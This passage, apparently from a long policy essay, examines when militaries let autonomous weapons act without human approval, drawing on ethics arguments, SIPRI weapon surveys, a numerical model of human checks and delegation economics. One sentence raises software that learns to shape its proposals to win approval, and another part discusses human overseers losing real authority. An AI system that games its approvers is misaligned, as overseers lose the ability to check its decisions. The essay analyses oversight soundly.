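Commanders also have a practical reason for restraint, because they want reliable weapons. Horowitz told Schneider that this is partly why he is not very worried about an American drone swarm running out of control.

A commander needs to know beforehand what a weapon will do, and a more capable system doesn't always make that easier. Large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, can do far more than the image classifier in a loitering munition. Yet Horowitz doubts that an autonomous weapon using one would pass the Pentagon's review, partly because it is hard to know how to test such models. The most capable software may therefore be among the last to be used in autonomous weapons.

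But this is a reason to wait for evidence, and good test results would remove it. It also protects some people better than others, because a crew soon notices a weapon that endangers its own side but may never find out if the weapon kills the wrong people in a distant village.

### Arguments that accuracy does not answer

In May 2021, the ICRC recommended that governments ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand or predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. It would allow their use only where no civilians are present, and would require human supervisors who can intervene and switch the weapon off. Greater predictability could exempt a weapon from the ban on unpredictable ones, but the ban on targeting people would apply however capable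 the weapon became. These are proposals for a new treaty, which governments are still negotiating.

*Killer Robots* (2007), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, contains the best-known argument about responsibility. Sparrow holds that nobody can fight justly unless someone can fairly be blamed for the deaths. Suppose a machine that learns from experience bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could do such things, and the more it learns for itself, the less its choices can be attributed to them. The officer who sent it couldn't control or foresee what it chose. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow concludes that this leaves a responsibility gap, in which no one can fairly be blamed, and that using such machines is therefore wrong.

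On this argument, greater capability can make the problem worse, because the less a machine's makers and users can foresee its behaviour, the weaker their responsibility for it becomes. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, raise a similar worry about AI in battle management, where many interacting parts can produce behaviour that nobody programmed. They quote an old IBM training manual, which concluded that a computer must never make a management decision because it can never be held accountable.

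Sparrow's argument about the officer is his weakest step. Someone who launches a weapon without knowing what it will do can be held responsible for that choice, much as a driver can for setting off with bad brakes. The international lawyer Marta Bo disputes that mistakes in war, whether or not AI causes them, must always leave a gap in accountability. Courts may still find it hard to convict, since most war crimes require intent or knowledge, and a commander who trusted a well-tested machine may have had neither. But a soldier who makes an honest mistake may also escape conviction. Bell (2025) also finds problems of accountability in unrestricted submarine warfare, landmines and "signature" drone strikes, which target people because their behaviour fits a pattern. Such gaps existed before AI, so keeping AI out would not be enough to close them.

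The dignity objection is about the person who is killed. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, put a version of it to the Human Rights Council in 2013. On this view, a machine doesn't understand that it is ending a life, so letting it decide who dies treats people as objects to process, even if it kills only those whom a soldier could lawfully have killed. *Crimes of Dispassion* extends the concern beyond individual killings. It argues that there are limits to how far people should systematise violence, and that colonial wars and genocides were systematic in this way.

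The legal scholar Heller (2023) thinks such critiques rely on an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons well. Real soldiers may kill in panic or hatred, or without seeing their victims. An artillery crew that shells a map reference doesn't contemplate anyone's humanity. If dignity requires someone to think about each victim, much ordinary warfare violates it too. If thinking about the victims as a group is enough, the commander at the river crossing has already done so. The dignity objection is strongest against machines that would pick out individual people, which the ICRC also wants to ban.

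Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, argues from his own mistake in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). During a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, intercepted radio traffic indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

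This story is an odd choice for defending accuracy, because the human had every advantage and still got it wrong. Ramos accepts that AI that flagged contradictions in the reports might have changed the outcome. He wants such systems to inform the decision without making it, because he thinks AI computes but doesn't judge. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and he thinks telling which requires understanding people and their intentions. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude.

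Ramos's case combines a forecast about machines with a principle about responsibility. His claim that machines can't judge a street scene is about capability, so better machines could refute it, however permanent he thinks the inability is. His acceptance of responsibility doesn't depend on that claim. It also counts against Sparrow's argument, because Ramos answered for an outcome he hadn't foreseen. But he had weighed the evidence about that particular target minutes earlier. An officer who had approved a large area the day before could say much less to account for the outcome.

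### What would remain if the machine made no mistakes

If a weapon never misidentified a target, armies could drop many of their checks on identification, and testers would have little left to find. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, seems to have in mind a condition that a good enough machine could meet. According to Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), he can see a future in which AI determines what to hit, but people must be confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

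The requirement that a human be answerable and an American commitment on nuclear weapons would both remain however low AI's error rate fell. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks this arguably makes sense because of their unique destructive power.

| Limit | Would better performance loosen it? |
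|---|---|
| Distinction and precaution | Largely: people still owe the duties, but could meet them with fewer checks of their own |
| Proportionality | Partly: software can estimate harm, but someone must judge what is excessive |
| Legal review, testing and senior review in the US | Yes: a weapon that passes can enter service |
| Commanders' demand for predictability | Yes, once the weapon has a good record |
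| A human who answers for each use of force | No, though one broad order may satisfy it |
| The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people | No, but it is not yet law |
| A human in the loop for nuclear use | No, but a president could change the policy |

The detailed limits cover what a weapon may attack, where and for how long, and armies can relax them as the weapon improves. The requirement that a human be answerable stays fixed, but it doesn't specify how much the machine may do under that person's authority. The strong version of the case for rules requires a specific limit that doesn't depend on how well the weapon performs. Outside nuclear weapons, the main example of such a limit is still a proposal.

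### How far "appropriate" can stretch

A commander could satisfy the answerability requirement with a very broad order. The brigade commander's box covered 6 square kilometres for half an hour. Suppose she instead authorised attacks on any tank within an area of 60 by 40 kilometres over two days. Measured by area multiplied by time, the second order is 38,400 times larger. The same accountable officer would have authorised it, yet the munitions would make nearly all the decisions about particular tanks.

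Horowitz accepts something close to this in air combat. He imagines a later generation of the drones that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside piloted fighters. A commander sends them to destroy enemy bombers, and they find the bombers and launch missiles without further approval. As in his air-to-air missile example, he thinks the commander has supplied the human judgment and remains accountable. The US government rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" for much the same reason that he rejects talk of loops, and this leaves "appropriate" with no clear minimum.

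Humanitarian law itself sets some limits. Additional Protocol I forbids treating clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single target for bombardment, so a commander can't lawfully draw a box around a town and order the destruction of everything military inside it. The duties of precaution and proportionality also become harder to meet as an order gets broader, because she knows less about who will be there on the second day. At sea, far from shipping lanes, she may know enough to meet them. Better surveillance and prediction would let her know more on land, so the lawful size of the box may grow with capability.

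Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, wants the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgment across the whole engagement instead of concentrating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. A definition could support the view that rules limit independence if it set a maximum area for an engagement or required a new decision whenever the facts behind the first one changed, but a looser definition would only describe what commanders already do.

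Official guidance has moved towards more delegation. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that envisages AI starting actions while humans monitor them. The article adds that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement describes current practice, which the directive would not stop the Pentagon from changing.

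Schneider put a more basic objection to Horowitz, asking why anyone should rely on any of these rules if the secretary of war tells commanders to kill everyone on a boat and no inspector general remains to object. Horowitz answered that this would be a problem of the Pentagon not following the law, not one specific to AI. He is right about where the fault lies, but a forecast that rules will limit independence has to assume that someone enforces them.

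This case also depends on governments not rewriting the rules as the machines improve. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 to account for what the Associated Press describes as AI's rapidly evolving capabilities. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* gives a 90-day deadline, followed by annual reviews. The order does call for AI that respects the chain of command, so the Pentagon could keep an accountable commander over every weapon while changing how much that commander must decide.

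## The case that intelligence and independence vary separately

Supporters of the capability view and supporters of the rules view can agree that better software will put pressure on armies to hand over lethal decisions, but they disagree about whether rules can withstand it. On the separate-dimensions view, most of that pressure doesn't come from intelligence. A contact mine in 1914 had no computer, yet it could sink a ship that nobody had chosen. A program that ranks targets for a modern headquarters is far more sophisticated, but it can't fire anything.

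### What the view claims

The view builds on the three dimensions of autonomy that Scharre and Horowitz distinguish in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015). They call a machine's intelligence "a separate concept from its ability to perform a task on its own".

The distinction shows that intelligence and independence are different things, but they could still tend to increase together, as height and weight do. Whether they do in weapons depends on what armies have built and how they have used it.

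Antonio Missiroli wrote *Are Autonomous Weapons also Intelligent?* while he was NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges. He points out that automatic weapons such as landmines have long existed, and that nearly all current weapons are at best semi-autonomous. He connects autonomy to battlefield conditions more than to intelligence, because an uncrewed vehicle needs some autonomy to stay useful where the enemy is interfering with it. He also thought that such weapons cost too much to throw away, but cheap attack drones in Ukraine have since made that less true.

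The philosopher George Lucas, who taught military ethics at the US Naval Academy, makes the stronger claim that an unsupervised "targeting decision" by a machine is impossible, because a machine without consciousness can't deliberate. He distinguishes a machine's ability to direct and manage itself from intention and deliberation, which he thinks require consciousness. He expects robots to join human forces and multiply their strength, not replace them.

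Lucas's conclusion would hold however much software improved, unless it became conscious, but only because of how he defines a decision. When a mine sinks a ship, no machine has made a decision in his sense, and no human has decided about that ship either. Armies could leave a great deal of killing to machines without any machine making such a decision. His argument is a good reason not to blame the mine, but it doesn't help predict how many targets people will stop choosing themselves.

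### Four weapons that needed no machine learning

The best evidence for the separate-dimensions view comes from weapons that acted alone long before software could learn to recognise anything.

| Weapon | What it sensed | What it did without a person | What made that tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval mine | A ship's touch, magnetism, noise or water pressure | Exploded near whichever ship set it off | It stayed in one place, which the navy that laid it knew |
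| Phalanx ship gun in automatic mode | The distance, path and speed of objects on its radar | Picked out threats and fired at them | Few harmless objects fly fast at a warship, the crew had only seconds, and they could switch it off |
| Harpy anti-radar munition | Signals from certain types of radar | Searched an area, picked a radar and dived into it | Its target had a distinctive signal, and its simple rule made it predictable |
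| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | Ships, by radar | Searched an area of sea and attacked a ship it found | Ships stand out on open water, and few people are there apart from ships' crews |

Mines are the simplest weapons that can kill without a human deciding to fire. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes a landmine as a single rule: explode if the weight on it falls between two values. Governments have restricted such weapons. A 1907 Hague convention requires anchored contact mines to become harmless if they break loose, and most states have since banned anti-personnel landmines, which a child can set off as easily as a soldier.

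A mine can become more independent without becoming much more intelligent. An encapsulated torpedo mine waits on the seabed until a ship passes, then releases a torpedo that homes in on a target. Its extra independence comes mostly from the torpedo's ability to move, which is why Scharre and Horowitz consider it closer to a loitering munition than to an ordinary mine. The United States has retired its version, but Scharre and Horowitz reported in 2015 that Russia and China had one in service, the PMK-2.

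The Phalanx's computer checks whether an object is coming closer, whether it is on course to hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. It ignores anything outside a range of speeds that the crew can adjust. Guns of this type usually lack the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft by an electronic signal, so their safety depends heavily on what else is in the sky. The Phalanx can attack fast boats as well as missiles, but its land-based relative, the Centurion, can engage only incoming projectiles. SIPRI attributes the difference mainly to the higher risk on land of hitting the wrong thing. If so, the gun has less independence on land because of where it is, not because its software is worse.

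Lack of time can be an even stronger reason to let a weapon act alone. Some tanks carry active protection systems, which detect an approaching rocket or missile and shoot it down just before it hits. According to SIPRI, a system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fired it from at least 400 metres away. Nobody could approve a shot in that time, and all 17 models in the survey complete the whole engagement alone. The oldest dates from 1978.

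The Harpy, a loitering munition, shows how independence can come from endurance. Scharre and Horowitz compare it with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. The HARM flies up to 90 kilometres at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. A pilot has to fire it at a particular radar or it will probably find nothing. The Harpy flies up to 500 kilometres at 185 kilometres an hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to look for a target that nobody has located yet. A loitering munition may have no better sensor or algorithm than a missile like the HARM, but it needs less human direction because it can stay in the air longer.

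Horowitz argued in 2016 that the Harpy isn't inherently unpredictable, because it doesn't run a complicated algorithm. But a radar's distinctive signal contains no information about the people nearby, so whoever launches the Harpy has to consider them beforehand.

The Tomahawk anti-ship missile entered American service in the 1980s and left it in the 1990s. The United States then went for years without a comparable weapon in service. If greater capability reliably brought greater independence, the US Navy might have replaced the Tomahawk with a better missile that searched alone. The United States, Britain and Germany also started several loitering weapons that would have attacked by themselves, but none got beyond research and development. One of these, LOCAAS, a small American munition for hunting tanks, ended in 2007. SIPRI names controversy over autonomous targeting as a key reason for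 the cancellations, besides cost and technical trouble. The US Air Force reportedly didn't want a weapon it couldn't control at all times.

### What the surveys counted

A broad survey is less likely to mislead than a few striking examples. Boulanin and Verbruggen catalogued 381 military systems that twelve large arms-producing countries had fielded or were developing by April 2017, each with at least one autonomous function. They used industry guides, company websites, news reports and interviews, sought three independent sources for each system, and graded the information's reliability. Of the 381 systems, 175 are armed, 195 are unarmed and 11 are unclear.

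Movement was the function that armed forces had automated most often. In 277 systems, software handled some of it, such as following a route or landing, usually to supplement remote control. In 154 systems, software supported some part of targeting. These divide as follows:

- 50 only advised a person, who decided whether to attack
- 49 could attack without a person's direct involvement
- 31 advised a person, but SIPRI couldn't establish whether they could also attack alone
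- 24 were sensor systems that found targets for others, nearly all of them known to be unarmed

The weapons with the most independence used some of the simplest decision rules. Most of the 49 systems that could attack alone were defences against incoming missiles and shells. Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. Radars and computers have improved greatly since then, but SIPRI finds that the operating principle hasn't changed. Software that recognises ground targets dates from the 1970s, and in 2017 it still compared sensor data with stored patterns. Machine learning, the most capable technique available, was almost entirely confined to experiments.

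Some of the more sophisticated systems have less independence. The MQ-4C Triton, an American surveillance drone, can plan its own route and classify what it detects, but it carries no weapons. Aegis, which coordinates a whole warship's defences and attacks, may run fully automatically only when protecting the ship from anti-ship cruise missiles.

SIPRI found automatic air defences in at least 89 countries, 63 of which had more than one type. Two years earlier, Scharre and Horowitz had counted at least 30 countries that used or were developing defences with a human-supervised autonomous mode. SIPRI counted automatic air defences in general, including Soviet designs from the 1950s, so the difference doesn't mean that 59 countries acquired them in between.

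Heather Roff, then a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford, built another dataset. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Problem Defining Autonomous Weapons*, it covers 284 deployed systems from five arms-exporting countries and records which of about 20 features, such as navigation, homing, target identification and firing, each system has. The dataset includes many guided munitions, which SIPRI left out because there were too many to map. Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here* reports that the study raised the possibility of machines replacing human decisions instead of informing them.

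Neither dataset can show whether independence grew with sophistication. SIPRI's covers a single year and doesn't rate each system's intelligence. Roff's method gives the same "yes" for target identification to a crude pattern matcher as to a far better classifier. She also objected that the US definition of an autonomous weapon leaves unclear whether "select" means more than "detect", and the number of autonomous weapons in any survey depends on the answer. A proper test would follow the same kinds of weapon through several generations and record how well they perceive and what their users let them do.

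Two surveys by campaigners describe a trend more confidently. *Where to draw the line*, published by the Dutch peace organisation PAX in 2017, the same year as SIPRI's survey, finds that weapons are becoming more autonomous in selecting and attacking targets. But PAX chose weapons that illustrate the trend, so its list can't show how common they are. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) reports that producers have multiplied beyond the United States, western Europe, Israel and South Korea to include China, Russia, Turkey and eastern Europe. It also reports that older weapons were mostly fixed defences with narrow targets, while newer ones cover larger areas for longer and may look for more complex targets. A campaign for a ban has reason to emphasise growth, but this difference between older and newer weapons is what one would expect if capability is starting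 to matter more.

### How capability can strengthen human control

Some supporters of the separate-dimensions view also argue that a more capable weapon can give people *more* control. For most of history, nobody could redirect a projectile after launching it. The Block IV land-attack Tomahawk, which is a different weapon from the anti-ship Tomahawk, has a communications link that lets users change its target in flight. Scharre and Horowitz argue that guided weapons in general have given people greater control over force, because an air force can now hit one building, or one floor of it, where it once had to bomb a whole district.

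Accuracy is not quite the same as control, however. A guided bomb is more likely to hit the chosen building, but guidance doesn't ensure that somebody chose the building carefully. Guided weapons support the claim about control when they carry out a person's choice more exactly, but not when they search for a target that no person has chosen.

The Harpy's successors are a better example because the human role changed as the weapon improved. The Harop and the Harpy NG can still hunt radars alone, but they also give operators the option, which the original Harpy lacked, of a mode in which a person watches and can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. Operators seem to prefer this mode for valuable targets such as armoured vehicles. Azerbaijan reportedly used it in April 2016, when its Harops hit six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh, including a bus full of volunteers.

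The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, can detect a person up to 3 kilometres away in daylight. Its maker, DODAAM, designed it to find, warn and shoot intruders without human help. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire. DODAAM says all its customers use that mode. Another South Korean gun, the SGR-A1, could reportedly recognise raised hands as a sign of surrender, but it also had to hand over to an operator before firing. A landmine can't recognise surrender at all, yet it detonates without an operator's approval.

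Clearer displays could also help. Before the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis system had correctly detected that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian signal, but the crew took it for a combat aircraft descending towards them. SIPRI concludes that human supervision can itself cause trouble if the crew lack training or the display is too complicated for an emergency. A screen that made the climb obvious might have saved the airliner. The accident shows that people need better displays, but it doesn't show that these would overcome what a frightened crew already believes. Crews have also failed to stop automated systems' own mistakes, as when the Patriot air defence system shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

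A machine could also ask for help when it meets something unexpected. SIPRI considered this out of reach in 2017, partly because software could recognise spoken words but had great difficulty understanding what people meant. Chatbots have since removed much of that obstacle. A harder problem is that a machine has to notice it might be wrong before it will ask. SIPRI cites an experiment in which image-recognition software identified meaningless patterns as familiar objects with more than 99 percent confidence, and software that confident wouldn't ask for help. A drone also can't ask anyone while its link is jammed, and a ship's gun has no time to wait for an answer.

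These improvements make human control easier, but they don't require it. A Harop operator can choose the fully autonomous mode, and the owner of a Super aEgis II can turn off the password requirement. Capability is better described as giving armies more ways to divide control between people and weapons than as pushing weapons towards more or less independence. An army's choice then depends on the target, the time available, the communications link and its orders.

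### The reply from the capability view

Supporters of the capability view can accept all these examples and point out that mines, ship guns and the Harpy acted alone because their surroundings made targets easy to recognize. Targets are harder to recognize in a market street. Capability may therefore largely determine where independent weapons can be used, even if it has little effect on whether such weapons exist.

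SIPRI found that target recognition worked reliably in good weather against a plain background, but that false detections rose sharply in bad weather or clutter. The software could mostly recognise only large, well-defined objects such as tanks, aircraft and radars. Sentry guns could detect a person but couldn't distinguish a civilian from a soldier. Horowitz expected the risk of failure to grow as a machine does more of the work of telling targets apart.

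The British Dual-Mode Brimstone is an early example of better perception letting a weapon act more independently in a harder environment. Its operator can assign it an area on land instead of a particular target. The missile then uses high-resolution radar to look for armoured vehicles, and reportedly rejects cars, buses and buildings. A missile that couldn't distinguish a tank from a bus would be much harder to use this way. Even so, the operator must first assess whether civilians or friendly forces are in the area.

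Militaries can also simplify a weapon's surroundings instead of making the weapon smarter. Crews give air defence systems the flight paths of civilian aircraft and use them to mark zones where it is safe to fire. An army can close a road or fence off a border. Whether a weapon can act alone depends on whether it perceives well enough for the place where it is working, so a crude weapon could act alone at sea while a much better one still needed an operator in a town.

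Simple surroundings don't explain everything, though. The open sea is about as simple as they get, yet the United States gave up both its anti-ship Tomahawk and its encapsulated torpedo mine while keeping the Phalanx. Recognising ships is unlikely to have become harder for machines since then. Time pressure may have mattered, since the Phalanx has to fire within seconds, while a crew hunting a distant ship often has time to find it first. Budgets and the end of the Cold War may have mattered too, so the comparison is suggestive at best. But it fits the view that intelligence and independence vary separately better than the view that militaries grant independence wherever their machines can handle it.

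The reason experts gave for keeping people involved would no longer apply if the technology improved. When SIPRI announced its survey, Verbruggen said that people had to remain the arbiters of targeting decisions "given the limitations of current technology". The buyers of the Super aEgis II also feared mistakes, and some of them might have done without the password if the gun had made fewer.

The older record is therefore good evidence that weapons need better perception before they can act alone in cluttered places. It is much weaker evidence that armies will let them act alone once they perceive well enough, because hardly any weapon had reached that point by 2017. At the time, SIPRI thought it unlikely that armies would soon field weapons with machine learning. Drones in Ukraine now use image recognition in places where soldiers, vehicles and civilians mix, so they are a much harder test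 than a ship's gun of the view that intelligence and independence vary separately.

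## When it pays to drop the human check, with numbers

A commander who requires a person to approve each strike avoids some mistakes but loses time and sometimes the target. A small model can compare these gains and losses on one scale. All its numbers are fictional, so they show whether a change favors keeping or dropping the check, but not how accurate a real weapon would have to be.

Suppose a correct strike is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −20, and the machine gets a share *e* of its strikes wrong. If it acts alone, the average value per engagement is (1 − e) − 20e, or 1 − 21e. If a person checks every strike first, the check halves the errors but takes time and attention worth *k*, so the average value is 1 − 10.5e − k. This assumes the person turns each error they catch into a correct strike. If they only cancelled those strikes, the average value would be 1 − 11e − k, which hardly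 changes the results.

The human check is worth keeping when the loss it prevents, 10.5e, exceeds the loss it causes, k. If k is 0.1 and the error rate e is 5 percent, the check prevents a loss of about 0.53. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, it prevents a loss of only about 0.05, which is less than k. The break-even error rate is about 0.95 percent, or one wrong strike in 105. Below that rate, the commander gains by letting the machine act alone, as expected under the competence argument.

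But the argument depends on k, the burden of a check, staying constant. If better displays cut k from 0.1 to 0.02, the break-even error rate falls to about 0.2 percent. If the error rate and k fall in the same proportion, the check remains as worthwhile as before, however good the machine becomes.

### Jamming and the cost of a mistake

Now suppose jamming prevents a person from checking 40 of every 100 engagements, and the force abandons those 40. The yield with the check falls to 60 percent of its earlier value, while the yield of a machine that acts alone stays the same.

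| Situation | Machine acts alone | Person checks each strike | Acting alone yields more below an error rate of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links intact, a wrong strike costs 20 | 1 − 21e | 0.9 − 10.5e | 0.95% |
| Jamming blocks 40 of 100 checks | 1 − 21e | 0.54 − 6.3e | 3.1% |
| Links intact, a wrong strike costs 100 | 1 − 101e | 0.9 − 50.5e | 0.2% |

For a machine that errs 2 percent of the time, keeping the human check scores 0.69 when the links work, and acting alone scores 0.58. Under jamming, the check's score falls to 0.41, while the score for acting alone stays at 0.58. The enemy can therefore make acting alone the better option by jamming the links, even though the machine is no more capable. This is what one would expect on the separate-dimensions view. Capability still matters, because a machine that erred 5 percent of the time would do worse alone than with the check even under jamming.

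Making mistakes more harmful has the opposite effect. A machine good enough to act alone against ships far out at sea may not be good enough to do so beside a hospital, even if its error rate is the same in both places.

The choice depends on how much harm the decision-maker takes into account. If a wrong strike does 20 units of harm but the commander counts only 5, because the victims live far away and nobody investigates, the break-even rate with working links rises from 0.95 percent to about 3.3 percent. Courts and inspectors can therefore limit independence without a rule about machines, by holding commanders responsible for more of the harm.

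### What a fixed rule costs

A government could require the human check every time. Under jamming, if a wrong strike again counts as a loss of 20, this rule loses 0.46 − 14.7e per opportunity compared with letting the machine act alone.

| Error rate | Always check | Act alone | Cost of the rule | Check when the link works, otherwise act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
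| 1% | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| 0.5% | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.87 |

The rule applies whatever the machine's capability, as the rules view holds, but the loss from keeping it grows as the machine improves. The loss would peak at 0.46 with a flawless machine, with 0.40 coming from abandoned strikes and 0.06 from the time spent on checks. If communication links stayed intact, the loss could never exceed 0.1. A government that wants to keep the check and limit this loss might therefore do better to spend money on radios that resist jamming than to argue about how accurate its drones are.

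The last column shows a compromise, which is to keep the check wherever the link works and drop it only where the link fails. This is the best policy when the error rate is between about 0.95 and 4.8 percent. If the rate is lower, the machine should act alone everywhere. If it is higher, a strike without a check does more harm than good on average, so the force should abandon such strikes.

### Expertise and shared aims

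Economists have studied a similar choice inside firms since the 1970s, when Bengt Holmström asked how much a boss should let a better-informed subordinate decide. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) explains that delegating uses what the subordinate knows, but the subordinate may want something different from what the boss wants. In Holmström's analysis, the boss commits to a set of permitted decisions and lets the subordinate choose among them. The brigade commander at the river crossing did much the same when she let her munitions attack any tank inside a box.

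*Delegation and Communication* (Arve and Honryo, 2015) works through a simple case. The right decision is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the subordinate knows it. The subordinate always prefers a number higher than the right one by a fixed amount, the bias. The boss's loss is the square of the distance between the actual decision and the right one. Her best policy is to allow any decision up to 1 minus the bias.

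The number represents the amount of force to use. With a bias of 0.1, the boss caps it at 0.9, and her average loss is about 0.009. If she instead picked 0.5 every time without asking, she would lose about 0.083, nearly ten times as much. With a bias of 0.5, even the best cap leaves her no better off than picking 0.5 herself. Delegating to the expert helps when their aims are close, but the benefit disappears when they are far enough apart.

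A weapon has no career interests, but its objective can still differ from its commander's. Its designers may have trained it to find tanks, while the commander also wants to spare a bridge that her troops will need. A better classifier would find more tanks but do nothing to spare the bridge. Capability and shared aims are separate quantities in these models, and the capability view depends on both.

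Arve and Honryo also find that a boss delegates less when she is more likely to be available. This resembles the jamming case, although their subordinate can choose whether to report what it knows, while a drone with a jammed radio can't report at all.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) also seems to count against the human check. It finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the boss worse off unless the conflict of aims is extreme. Alonso and Matouschek note that employees who expect a boss to overrule them may act strategically, so the boss benefits less from their knowledge. But a conventional image classifier gives a tank the same score whether or not an officer will review it. Dessein's result would apply better to software that had learned to shape its proposals to win approval.

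### Who really decides

The model treats the check as either present or absent. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how a check can be present and still have little effect. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss who can always reverse a subordinate will sensibly approve the subordinate's proposals if she knows much less and their aims are close enough. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the boss keeps the formal authority.

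Their equations show why this may happen more often as the subordinate improves. Suppose the best choice is worth 100 to the boss, and the subordinate's favourite is worth 90 to her on average. If the subordinate knows the options half the time, relying on its advice yields 45, so she gains 55 by investigating for herself. If it knows them 95 percent of the time, relying on it yields 85.5 and investigating gains her only 14.5, so she will put less effort into checking even though her powers haven't changed.

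Aghion and Tirole add that a boss with too many subordinates loses real authority and endorses proposals that she would reject if she had time to study them. Urgency has a similar effect. But a boss investigates more when she has more to lose, and she tends to keep the decisions that matter most to her. Requiring an officer to approve each strike protects formal authority but doesn't guarantee that the officer has studied the target.

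One part of their theory applies poorly to AI. In a firm, giving someone formal authority helps mainly because that person then works harder to find good options. Software doesn't need this motivation, though the people working with it still do. Athey, Bryan and Gans find in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that an organisation that wants effort from its people may let them make the decision and even invest less in making the AI reliable. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) describes the danger that people "fall asleep at the wheel".

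The assumption that the human check catches half the errors could therefore fail as machines improve. If it caught only a tenth, the check would stop being worthwhile below an error rate of about 4.8 percent, compared with 0.95 percent when it catches half. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI weakens the skills people need to oversee it. Theirs is a position paper about AI agents in general, not weapons, but the same could happen in a targeting cell. An army might then drop the check because it had stopped working, and the machine's accuracy would be only an indirect cause.

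### What the model leaves out

The model counts each mistake separately, but drones that run the same software can all make the same mistake. If 100 drones each make one strike per operation, each with its own 1 percent chance of error, the fleet averages one wrong strike per operation. If instead a shared flaw misleads every drone in one operation out of a hundred, the average is still one. The model gives both fleets the same yield, but the second will eventually hit 100 wrong targets in a single operation. A person reviewing the strikes one at a time might notice the error after the third wrong target.

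The error rate also depends on what the enemy does. A machine that errs 0.5 percent of the time in trials yields about 0.9 without the human check. If the enemy then learns to hide its trucks among civilian ones and the error rate rises to 5 percent, the yield falls to −0.05. With the check, it would be about 0.38 if the links are working. A commander who dropped the check because of the trials would have read them correctly but wrongly assumed that the error rate was a fixed property of the machine.

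Escalation can raise the harm from a single error far above 20 or 100. If a drone patrolling a tense border destroys a neighbour's radar, it may start a war. If the harm is 10,000, letting the weapon act alone would be worthwhile only below an error rate of about one in 50,000, and an army would need an enormous number of trials to show that a weapon was that reliable.

Moral objections such as the one from dignity remain even at an error rate of zero. The calculation could include a penalty for every strike that no person approved. Under jamming, a penalty above 0.46, less than half the value of a correct strike, would justify keeping the check even with a flawless machine. But someone who thinks it wrong for a machine to decide who dies would probably find no penalty large enough, and would treat the objection as a limit on what the commander may choose, regardless of any improvement in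 yield.

The model also assumes that someone knows which strikes are correct and how bad the wrong ones are. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that as AI makes prediction easier, good data and clear judgment become more valuable, so greater reliance on AI makes people more important in war. Better software can reduce e, but people still have to decide whether a mistake counts as a loss of 20 or 100. They could decide that before launch, so the argument is a stronger case for keeping people involved than for having a person approve every strike.

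### Four questions that divide the views

The arithmetic can't show which of the three views is right, because they differ on which values to put into it and on how armies respond, but evidence on four questions could.

1. What has moved independence in the field? The capability view expects armies to drop checks as their software improves, even when links work and time allows. The separate-dimensions view expects the changes to follow jamming, speed and the type of target.

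2. Does the check still correct errors? If approval becomes a formality, the machine has gained real authority under an unchanged rule.

3. Does error fall where it matters? A low average helps the capability view only if it also holds in crowded streets, against an enemy who adapts, and for targets where a mistake would be most costly.

4. Do rules bend as their cost grows? In the model, halving the error rate from 2 to 1 percent under jamming raises the cost of the fixed rule from 0.17 to 0.31. The rules view needs governments to keep paying. The capability view expects them to add exceptions, starting with the engagements that nobody can check.

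## What drone warfare in Ukraine shows

The war in Ukraine offers unusually good evidence about why drones become more independent in the field. Software on attack drones has improved quickly since 2022, but jamming has also spread, trained pilots have been scarce, and small computers have become cheap enough to be disposable. These changes happened together, so any of them could explain why drones now do more by themselves. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable help separate the causes, because an enemy can't jam the cable.

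### How a strike with terminal guidance works

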